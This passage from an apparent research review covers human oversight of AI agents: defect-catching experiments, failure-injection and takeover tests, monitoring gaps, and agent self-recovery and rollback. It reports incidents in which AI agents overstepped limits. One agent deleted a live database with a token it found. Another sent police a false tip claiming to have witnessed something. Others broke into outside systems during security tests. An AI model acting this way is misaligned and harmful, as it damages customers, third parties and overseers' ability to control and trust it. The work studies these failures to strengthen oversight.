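People fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues coded what participants did, which shows where their checking broke down:

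| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the compulsory one | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

(The last row includes one defect in each round that people fixed without following all these stages.)

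Nearly everyone did some checking, but many people ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own code, without considering what might be wrong with it. A company that only counted checks would therefore wrongly conclude that oversight was working. In five tasks, people had evidence of the defect in front of them and didn't recognise what it meant.

Participants may have improved in the second round because they had become more skilled or merely because they had become more suspicious. They had practised, but they had also seen their first-round results, and one said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants wrongly changed correct code, so there is no false-alarm rate to help separate the two explanations. The better-targeted checks suggest at least some gain in skill.

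People's confidence was almost no help in identifying defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where people failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.12 when they had failed and 4.30 when they had succeeded. Seeing their results didn't significantly improve how well their confidence matched their success.

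Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they fixed the defect. A reviewer's report of checking less thoroughly than usual may therefore be worth taking seriously, even if the reviewer is sure the work is right.

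More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

#### The effect of a visible failure

A failure might make people more careful with the agent's next piece of work, and a single success might make them relax again. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent did one correct task in between.

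The evidence for this is thin. The 11 tasks came from six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the easiest defect, and one of 12 fixed the hardest. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result only suggestive.

People who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round fixed it about 40% of the time. The 50% rate straight after a failure isn't much higher, so most of the contrast comes from the very low score of the six people in the other group, which is another reason for caution. A convincing test would need many more people and would vary the number of successes after a failure.

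### Time, gaze and heart rate

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart activity to look for signs of careless checking. A computer that could detect careless checking as it happened could warn the operator before they approved the work.

The time people spent on a task was the clearest sign of whether they had fixed its silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so this doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. People who fixed the defect also spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, but a pause, like a slow approval, doesn't prove that they were.

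Gaze was less reliable. Across all participants, those who corrected the defect made fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) per minute than those who didn't, 147 against 167. But the 16 people who corrected one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded. A warning system based on the overall pattern would have misjudged many of these people.

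Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch didn't distinguish fixed defects from missed ones, or tasks with defects from tasks without. Signs of physical arousal fell over the session, probably because people got used to the laboratory. A second heart sensor, in the glasses participants wore, produced data too noisy to use. All these measures were averages over whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief reaction when someone noticed a problem.

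Even a clear change in gaze doesn't show that people are finding more errors. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled sections, but the length of their saccades didn't change, which suggests that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but chose not to score whether reviewers found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

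Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at the faulty lines found more faults. Tracking gaze may therefore be more useful for checking whether reviewers looked at a particular line than for measuring how attentive they are in general. In everyday work, however, nobody knows in advance which line is faulty.

### How developers check agents at work

Laboratory participants review work that they didn't ask for and won't have to use. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines how developers oversee agents in their own jobs. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 but didn't watch them work. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

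The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, worked out a plan with it, and split large jobs into pieces small enough to review. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most of their checking came afterwards, when they relied on four shortcuts, several of which resemble the mistakes in the experiments:

| Developers' shortcut | Related experimental result |
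|---|---|
| Treating a good plan as evidence of good work | People accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) |
| Treating passed tests as proof that code is correct | People failed to fix 43 of 71 defects that had passed the automatic checks (Dissanayake and colleagues) |
| Skimming the output and the agent's summary | A participant believed a log that misreported the contents of a cart (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) |
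| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | Beginners fixed the fewest silent defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) |

Together, the interviews and experiments make a reasonable case that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory, although the interviews can't show how many errors these shortcuts let through and the experiments can't show how often developers use them. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary when there is more output than anyone can read, and some are sensible in the right conditions. For example, passed tests are good evidence that code works if they cover every important requirement. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were good enough.

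Developers also checked the agent's work more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Experiments mostly don't capture this difference. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said that the tasks had felt unimportant and that they would have checked serious work more carefully. Professionals may catch more errors in their own important work than the experiments suggest. But in real work, errors are rarer, projects are longer and nobody warns developers that errors might be present, all of which make errors harder to catch. Nobody has measured whether the extra care outweighs these difficulties.

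Both kinds of evidence are also limited because they come from small tasks. The interviewed developers mostly gave their agents short jobs, and each Python task involved a single function. Current agents can do work that would take a person a day or more, which gives a reviewer far more to read.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations have mostly been disappointing as a way to help people find errors. Kaufman and Murali added a plain-language comment to most of their assertions, and the comments brought no overall benefit. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and they raised people's confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment.

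Showing people evidence without the AI's conclusion seems more promising. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written text, which improved their accuracy. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it displayed only search results and evidence. This could explain why the specification's green ticks raised confidence without helping people catch more errors. An interface could keep the links to the evidence and leave out the ticks, but this would need testing.

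Another approach is to have a second AI criticise the work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds it mixed. People did better with a model called CriticGPT than they did alone, but no better than the model did by itself. Debates between AI systems helped mainly when the debaters had information that the human judge lacked.

Better trace viewers make information easier to find. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how it spent its time and which files it produced. Their accuracy was 80% with an existing viewer and 93% with AgentGUI. Reviewers need to be able to find such facts, but the test didn't measure whether people could tell that an agent's work was wrong.

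#### Planting errors in everyday work

Seeded errors might also help people find real ones. Airport security systems already project images of fake weapons into luggage scans and tell the screener afterwards that the image was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried something similar with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Half the students also completed 50 test trials, mixed in with the others, that always contained a T and ended by pointing it out. With the test trials, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials and raised almost no extra false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the feedback mattered less than the impression that targets were common.

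Many other remedies for missed rare targets have failed. Becker and colleagues' examples include forcing people to wait before answering, splitting the display in two, and using an eye tracker to show people which areas they hadn't looked at. Results for having a second person repeat the search are mixed. Planted cases aren't clearly better than a second person. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding them did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

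Planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os, the test trials helped most with whichever letter appeared in them more often. If a company planted misread dates and missing refunds in an agent's work, its reviewers might get better at finding those errors but still miss a kind that nobody had thought to plant.

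## Testing whether operators can step in and put things right

An operator who notices that an agent has gone wrong has to find the cause, stop the damage and repair what the agent has done. The longer the agent keeps running, the more there is to repair. Tests of intervention therefore measure time as well as accuracy, and compare the time the operator needs with the time left before the error does harm.

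### Four intervals and a deadline

Recovery by people breaks down into four intervals:

| Interval | What the operator does | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Notices the error, counting from the moment it began | The operator realises that something is wrong |
| Diagnosing | Looks for the cause | The operator knows enough to choose a remedy |
| Acting | Stops or corrects the agent | The damage stops growing |
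| Restoring | Repairs records, systems or customers' accounts | Everything is right again, or as close as anyone can get it |

An operator can diagnose a fault before or after stopping the agent, and the order makes a large difference. Suppose an agent that enters invoices starts to misread dates, writing 50 wrong records a minute, and the operator notices after 20 minutes. If the operator spends 15 minutes finding the cause and then two minutes stopping the agent, it will have written 50 × 37 = 1,850 wrong records. If the operator stops the agent first, the total is 50 × 22 = 1,100, because the agent writes no records during the diagnosis. At 30 seconds a record, correcting them by hand would take about 15 hours in the first case and 9 in the second.

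Now suppose that a payment program reads the records an hour after the first error. The operator has used 37 minutes in either case, so 23 remain. Correcting the records by hand is hopeless, but a script that takes ten minutes would finish in time. Had the operator noticed after 35 minutes instead of 20, even the script would have finished two minutes late. In general, the operator prevents the harm if

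*t*(detect) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(act) + *t*(restore) < *t*(harm).

The operator can also gain time by delaying the harm. Postponing the payment run might take one phone call, and a good test should give credit for it. But some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, do their harm at once, so the operator can only usefully intervene before the agent acts.

Average times can hide the worst outcome, in which an operator never notices the failure. Suppose 20 operators try each of two displays. With the first, 12 notice the failure after an average of four minutes and eight never notice. With the second, 18 notice after an average of six minutes and two never do. The first display looks faster because the average leaves out those who never noticed. The share of operators who finish before the deadline is a fairer measure because it counts everyone.

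### Injecting a failure without warning

Researchers can measure detection time only if they know when the error began, so they usually cause it themselves, a method called failure injection. The agent is still running when the error occurs, so the operator can change the outcome, which isn't possible when errors are planted in finished work.

In a typical session, the operator learns the job and then supervises an agent that works well for a while. The researcher then makes the agent fail without warning, for example by swapping day and month in the data it receives. The software records when the failure began, when the operator first opened an affected record, when they paused the agent and when they applied a correction. The researcher can ask the operator after the session what they thought caused the failure, since asking earlier would reveal that something had gone wrong.

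Researchers should score the operator's response and its results as well as its speed. An operator might pause the agent within a minute but then delete 200 good invoices along with the bad ones. Researchers can detect this damage by comparing the final records with a correct copy. Some sessions should also contain no failure, so that researchers can count needless stops as false alarms.

A comparison group should do the same job by hand and meet the same problem. If this group takes eight minutes to fix it and operators who had been supervising the agent take twelve, then having only watched added about four minutes. Without the comparison group, researchers can't tell whether the operators were out of practice or the problem was hard.

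The method needs many participants because each person can be surprised only once. After the first failure, people expect another, as did the programmer who suspected a trap in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. If 18 of 30 operators respond correctly to their first failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Researchers can get a more precise figure by running more failures per person, but it will apply to operators who are already on their guard.

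### Choices that change the result

Whether operators catch an agent's failure can depend on how rare the failure is, how long the agent works well beforehand and whether the operators have anything else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, showed the effect of the last two. They had 40 people use a flight simulator with an automatic system that was meant to detect engine problems but sometimes missed them. When people also had to steer and manage fuel, they caught far fewer of the system's misses if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. This difference appeared only after about 20 minutes. When people only had to monitor, they caught the misses very well regardless of the system's reliability.

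A ten-minute test in which the operator watches a single agent could make almost any system look safe. At work, people often start agents so that they can do something else. Research on rare targets also suggests that an operator who sees one failure a month will probably be slower to report it than a volunteer who sees three in an hour.

Laboratories cannot reproduce months of reliable service, but a company can run drills during ordinary work, injecting the failure into a copy of its systems to avoid damage. Few companies seem to have done this. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. All 19 with agents in production kept a person involved in high-risk actions, but only four of the 25 had rehearsed an incident involving AI or an agent. The sample is too small to give a rate for industry as a whole, but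 it suggests that some companies depend on human intervention without having checked that it works.

### Taking over when automation fails

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports a classic takeover experiment. People chose routes in a simulated car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice using specialists' rules. The five levels of help ranged from none to a system that made the choice itself. Then the expert system failed and people had to choose alone.

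The people who had handed over most of the decision took longer to decide for themselves. They also had lower situation awareness. They knew the facts in front of them about as well as the others did but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from working through the information to passively receiving it. If so, adding to the display may not help, because the operators already had the information.

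How well people recover from a failure also depends on which part of the work they had handed over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a fast-changing control task at various levels of automation, with several automation failures. Automation helped most when it carried out decisions, as long as it worked. But when it failed, people who had stopped carrying out the task themselves recovered less well.

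In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for the same trade-off across 18 experiments. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which is higher when the system does more of the work or takes over later stages, such as choosing an action instead of only gathering information. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also tended to lower situation awareness and to worsen performance when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when systems went from helping people interpret information to choosing what to do.

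An agent that plans and acts is well past that point, so its operators have reason to worry if the pattern holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that it does. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they tested professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant and didn't find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because it used the wrong kind of automation, didn't measure routine performance and might have had too few participants to detect the effect. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off.

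The reply gives good reasons not to treat the nuclear study as refuting the trade-off, but it doesn't show that the trade-off exists in a control room, where trained crews can rely on procedures and colleagues. A company should expect takeovers to get harder as an agent does more, and should test its own operators, because the existing experiments don't show how much harder.

Keeping people involved in the work, the obvious remedy, doesn't always succeed. In the experiment by He and colleagues, editing the agent's plan or checking each action made people no better at judging its results. The experiment didn't include a sudden failure after a long reliable period, so it doesn't show whether involvement would help people take over in that situation. Unlike a pilot, someone supervising an invoice agent can usually pause it and take an hour to understand the problem, so understanding it correctly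 matters much more than deciding a few seconds sooner.

### Passing an unfinished problem to someone else

An incident can outlast a shift, and the person who detects a problem may not know how to fix it. A handover test measures whether a second operator can take over the work. The first operator deals with an injected failure until the researcher stops them at a set moment and asks for a written handover. The second operator, who has seen none of the incident, reads the handover and then states what the team thinks is wrong, what it has already done, and what the next safe step is.

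In the invoice example, good answers might be that the agent is probably reading the day and month in the wrong order, that the first operator paused it at 2:22 and has corrected 400 records by script, and that someone should postpone the payment run before correcting any more. The second answer is easy to neglect, but if the script swaps day and month, running it again on those 400 records will make them wrong again.

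The researcher knows the cause of the problem and can check each answer against it. The second operator's understanding of the handover and the handover's accuracy are worth scoring separately, because the second operator might perfectly repeat the first one's mistaken belief that the supplier sent bad data, and then waste an hour on the phone to the supplier. If the first operator writes "probably" and includes the evidence for and against, the second has a chance to notice the mistake. A comparison group that gets only the agent's trace would show whether the handover saves time.

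The same test applies when the agent hands a problem to a person. The trace is especially important then, because the agent's summary may contain the error. The agent that reported waiting for Alex Turner would have given its operator a wrong hypothesis and left out the account renaming, the action the operator most needed to reverse.

### What is missing in network operations

Computer networks may offer better evidence, because network engineers have long measured how quickly they detect faults and restore service. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 sources on agents that help run networks and cloud services. In a typical job, a service slows down after a software update. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few searches to narrow down the cause, and proposes a remedy such as switching off a new feature. Any change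 should then pass automatic checks and go to a small part of the system first, with a way to undo it if things get worse.

The evidence is fairly strong for the first half of the job, where the agent reads records and diagnoses the fault. It is much less complete once agents change settings and act on their own, which is when an operator might have to rescue the system. Bilal and colleagues call for tests that cover the whole job, including recovery and human intervention, and note that the field has no stable set of tasks for such tests. They drew their own proposed measures from earlier work and have not tried them out on operators.

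They also insist on separating direct evidence about these agents from evidence borrowed from other fields. For example, a program that checks network settings may be reliable even if no one has shown that an agent uses it properly. By that standard, the takeover experiments are also borrowed evidence. They give good reasons to test operators of language-model agents, but most of those tests have not been done yet.

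Until then, real incidents are some of the best evidence available. They show which interval took the most time, but not how often operators fail, because companies seldom publish the cases that went well.

### PocketOS: quick to notice, slow to restore

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the system when it had a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held both the live data and Railway's backups of it, and the deletion took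 nine seconds.

Crane was at his computer during the deletion. He told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he watched it happen and then began getting texts because systems were going down. Within ten minutes he had contacted Railway's chief executive. He noticed quickly but couldn't have stopped the deletion, because nobody can diagnose and stop a mistaken command within nine seconds. A person could have intervened only before the command ran, and Railway's interface didn't require confirmation. Crane argues that it should include a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself.

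Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. The command and the token's permissions are stronger evidence than this reply, which Crane treats as a confession, because they show how the agent could delete live data and an engineer can check them without trusting the agent's account.

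Restoring the data took by far the longest. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover it. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms piece bookings together from payment histories, calendars and emails. He expected the mismatched billing accounts alone to take weeks to fix.

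His account ends before the data was recovered. According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, Railway later restored it from disaster backups kept elsewhere. So a usable copy existed while the customers were rebuilding their bookings by hand, but for over a day nobody could tell them that. A rehearsal in which someone deleted a test volume and asked Railway to restore it would probably have exposed this delay in advance.

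Crane was in a dispute with both suppliers when he wrote, and he puts nearly all the blame on them. PocketOS itself had stored the token where the agent could find it, though Crane says he didn't know how broad the token's permissions were. The company also had no recent backup of its own.

### The police tip: 81 days before the police knew

The failure at PocketOS was obvious, but an error by another Anthropic model on 18 July 2026 set off no alarm. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide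 Tip* (2026) adds that the page contained no description.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and shut down the testing process the same day. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police then found the tip in their records and confirmed that the email announcing it was still in a spam folder. They called the delay "unacceptable", while Anthropic said it had told them as soon as its technical review was complete.

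The response took nine days counted from the discovery, but 81 days counted from the error. Companies that time their response from the first alert will leave out most of the delay in cases like this. When an agent changes someone else's records, the repair includes telling the owner. Here, the nine days also mattered because only the police could check whether detectives had acted on the tip.

Detection took a long time mostly because nobody had looked at the logs, which contained the tip all along. An alarm for broken rules might also have missed it, because the model's instructions did not clearly rule out sending a form. They told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything "destructive".

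Operators can also miss incidents when they search old logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched its transcripts after its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. It used an agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no further incident of similar severity. A log search can find an error only after it has happened, and the company found the fourth incident about seven months after it occurred.

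The false tip did little damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and the other cases it covers had "minimal real-world impact", which seems a fair description of the outcome. But as Novaknown points out, a spam filter and the police department's own review rules limited the damage, not anything at Anthropic. Novaknown also cites press reports that the company's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, 19 of them in August, while the tip lay unread. If Anthropic had found the tip in July, it might have stopped some of these, though it isn't clear that the same test produced both the tip and the applications.

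According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Failure injection would test that monitoring directly. The company could put a sensitive form on a private copy of a website, have an agent submit it at an unannounced time, and measure how long somebody takes to notice.

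## Testing whether agents recover and whether their effects can be undone

An operator doesn't need to step in if the agent fixes its own mistake first. Self-recovery means correcting the error, not completing the task, so an agent can recover from a wrong click and still fail to book the flight.

### How often agents fix their own errors

The basic measure is the share of errors that the agent resolves:

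recovered share = *R* / (*R* + *N*)

Here *R* is the number of errors the agent recovers from, and *N* is the number still unresolved when the run ends. Researchers measure speed by counting the steps from the start of an error to the agent's recognition of it, and from recognition to recovery. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, describe an agent searching for flights. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It noticed the error at step 5 and reopened the airline's website at step 8, so recognition took two steps and recovery another three.

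Duan and colleagues built ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 existing traces from agents that browsed websites, edited documents and moved between desktop applications. Two language models independently marked each error's onset, recognition and recovery, and specified what the trace would have to show for the error to count as resolved. Three researchers then checked every annotation. Where the models had disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole trace again and discussed it until they reached agreement. They could see the models' labels while checking, which may have influenced them.

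The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors in the collection (52%). In 172 of these cases, nobody could identify when the agent recognised its error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product. Recovery was usually fast, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78 steps. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it, but the time they then took to correct it varied much more.

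| Agent's model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Recovered share | Unresolved errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 61% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 33% | 0.49 |

The share of errors an agent recovers from can mislead if reported alone. Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors and so left slightly fewer unresolved per run. Newer models have surpassed all four and probably make fewer of these errors, but they could recover from a larger or smaller share, because the errors that remain may be the hard ones.

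Agents completed the task in 60% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18% of those where they recovered from some, and 21% of those where they recovered from none. Agents that fixed only some of their errors succeeded no more often than agents that fixed none. These figures don't prove that recovery causes success, since a hard task can make errors harder to fix and also make the run more likely to fail.

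Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from recovering. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of other types. But an agent that fixes one typing mistake is probably already good at fixing them, so it might have fixed the next one without learning from the first.

### Errors that look like success

An agent that types into the wrong box can see its mistake on the next screen, but one that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message saying the change succeeded. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested whether agents recover from errors that had changed a record and still needed repair. They took 129 such errors from agents' own attempts at tasks, saved the state just after each one, and had 12 models continue from there.

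Without help, the models corrected 2% of the errors. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21%. In 16% of its runs, it also met the other requirements, such as finishing the task and telling the user, if there was one, about the error.

This result isn't directly comparable with the 52% in ReInBench. Most models in the test inherited another model's mistake, 15 of the errors were impossible to fix, and for another 57 Dokme and colleagues couldn't establish whether a fix existed. But the result is still a strong reason not to expect agents to repair half of their silent errors.

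Most models did no better when told that an error had occurred, or even where it was. A repair plan raised the share of corrected errors to 11%, but correcting an error still often didn't complete the task. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 errors in customer-service tasks but never fulfilled the customer's request.

Whether an agent admits its errors matters to operators almost as much as whether it repairs them. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the simulated customer about the error in 74% of its customer-service runs. No other model did so in more than 6%.

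### When to step in

Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. The program used the task's goal and up to five recent steps. On new tasks it was right 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the agent's model, compared with 56% to 67% for always predicting recovery. It still missed 25% to 41% of the errors that the agents would not fix. It was also given the step where the error occurred, which an operator would first have to find.

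What an operator should do with such a prediction depends on costs. Let *p* be the chance that the agent recovers, *L* the loss if the error stays, and *c* the cost of intervening. Waiting loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while intervening costs *c*. The operator should therefore step in when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose an interruption costs $10 of the operator's time and *p* is 0.55, about the average for the desktop tasks in ReInBench. If a misfiled invoice would cost the firm $15, waiting loses 0.45 × $15 = $6.75 on average, so the operator should wait. If it would cost $200, waiting loses $90 on average, so the operator should step in. With a $200 invoice error, waiting makes sense only if *p* is above 0.95.

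The rule assumes that the operator knows *p*, that intervention always works, and that waiting costs nothing if the agent recovers. The last two assumptions are easy to relax. If *q* is the chance that the error gets fixed after an intervention, and *w* is the cost of the delay from waiting, the operator should step in when

(*q* − *p*)*L* + *w* > *c*.

An operator who fixes the error 80% of the time gains 0.25 × $200 = $50 on the larger invoice, which is still worth the $10. If the operator is no more likely than the agent to fix the error, only the cost of delay can justify stepping in.

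Only recoveries that happen before the harm occurs can count toward *p*. If a wrong email will go out in two steps, *p* may be nearer 0.3 than 0.55. People often need minutes to notice and diagnose a problem, so an agent that recovers in two steps may well finish before they can help.

Once an agent has taken an irreversible action, neither the agent nor the operator can remove the loss, so *p* and *q* are both zero and the operator has to decide beforehand whether to check the action. If *e* is the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and checking catches every mistake, a check is worthwhile when *eL* > *c*.

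For example, suppose 2% of an agent's deletions are wrong and each wrong one costs $2,000. A check that catches every wrong deletion saves $40 on average, so it is worth paying $10 for. If a tested backup could undo a wrong deletion for $50, the check would save only $1, and the operator should let the agent proceed. Without the backup, a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of the wrong deletions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, would save $5.44 per check, which is less than the check costs. The operator would then do better to pay for the backup than for the reviewer.

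### Comparing the same run with and without help

An ordinary run can't show whether an intervention helped, because nobody sees what the agent would have done without it. To compare the two, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, let an agent play a text-based household game up to a chosen point, then continued the run from that state twice, once with help and once without. They counted a task as a rescue if it succeeded only with help, and as a harm if it succeeded only without it. The average benefit, which corresponds to *q* − *p* in the rule above, is the rescue rate minus the harm rate.

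The help was a "refresh", in which the software looked at the surroundings again and showed the agent the result. In some runs, the researchers first gave the agent an out-of-date observation from two actions earlier. For 106 tasks, an immediate refresh had these effects:

| What the agent had seen | Rescues | Harms | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct observation | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
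| Out-of-date observation | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

Either change in the success rate could be due to chance. The 6.6-point figure does not show the ten runs that would have succeeded if the software had left the agent alone. A company that counted only successes after an intervention would credit the refresh with every task the agent would have finished without it.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to refresh only when it predicted a benefit. On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, the program fixed 11 failures and caused two, raising success from 70.3% to 73.3%. It never interrupted an agent that had correct information. A simpler program, which stepped in about as often but checked only whether something looked wrong, fixed six failures and caused none. The difference in success between the two programs could be due to chance.

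In a separate test, the full refresh rescued ten tasks. Eight of these also succeeded when the software looked again but hid the result from the agent. The new information therefore wasn't necessary for most of the rescues, and it isn't clear what was. Tests of help from operators should include a similar dummy intervention, such as a pause with no advice, to show whether the advice itself is useful.

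The experiment used one small model, Qwen3-14B, and fixed its choices so that both copies would behave identically without help. With agents that vary from run to run, researchers would have to continue each copy several times.

### How rollback works

Restoring an earlier state is the most direct repair, but few agent systems offer it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, describe one that works as follows:

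1. Before each action, the software saves a checkpoint containing the state of the environment and the agent's working history.
2. A language model reviews the run every four to eight steps, or when the agent asks for a rollback, and decides whether the agent should carry on.
3. If it shouldn't, the model narrows down where the trouble began and picks the latest checkpoint that avoids it.
4. The model writes notes on what the agent learned in the steps it is about to lose.
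5. The software restores the checkpoint, and the agent tries again with the notes.

In one run, the agent had to find a soap bottle and put it on a toilet, but used a spray bottle instead. The rollback returned the spray bottle to its cabinet. The notes listed what the agent had seen in the cabinets, so it didn't search them all again and found the soap on a countertop.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on household, science and general research tasks. It raised average success from 39% to 47% with the weakest of three models and from 72% to 77% with the strongest, compared with an agent that had no recovery method. Most of the gain required both the rollback and the notes. On the science tasks, the model DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 68% of the time without recovery, 69% with rollback alone, 70% with notes alone and 77% with both.

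After an agent tries to restore an earlier state, the screen can look identical while a hidden settings file has changed. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) test for such hidden differences in *Lost in Recovery*. They take a successful run, push the agent off course partway through, let it try to return, and then replay the remaining actions of the original run. If those actions no longer complete the task, the agent didn't fully restore the state.

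Agents seldom returned to an earlier state on their own in these tests. Their success rate rose more than tenfold when they were explicitly told to return to a particular state. Bang and colleagues also found that resuming from a good intermediate state solved more tasks than starting again, especially when the agent had few retries.

### Where rollback fails

Rollback doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake again. Yu and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to clean a cloth but first picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand. The reviewing model attributed the problem to the sink, and six of the nine rollbacks returned the agent to a point where it was still holding the towel. When one rollback did return it to a point before it had picked up the towel, the agent immediately picked it up again. By then its notes also contained the false claim that it couldn't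 pick up the cloth.

Wang and colleagues found that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough for recovery in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

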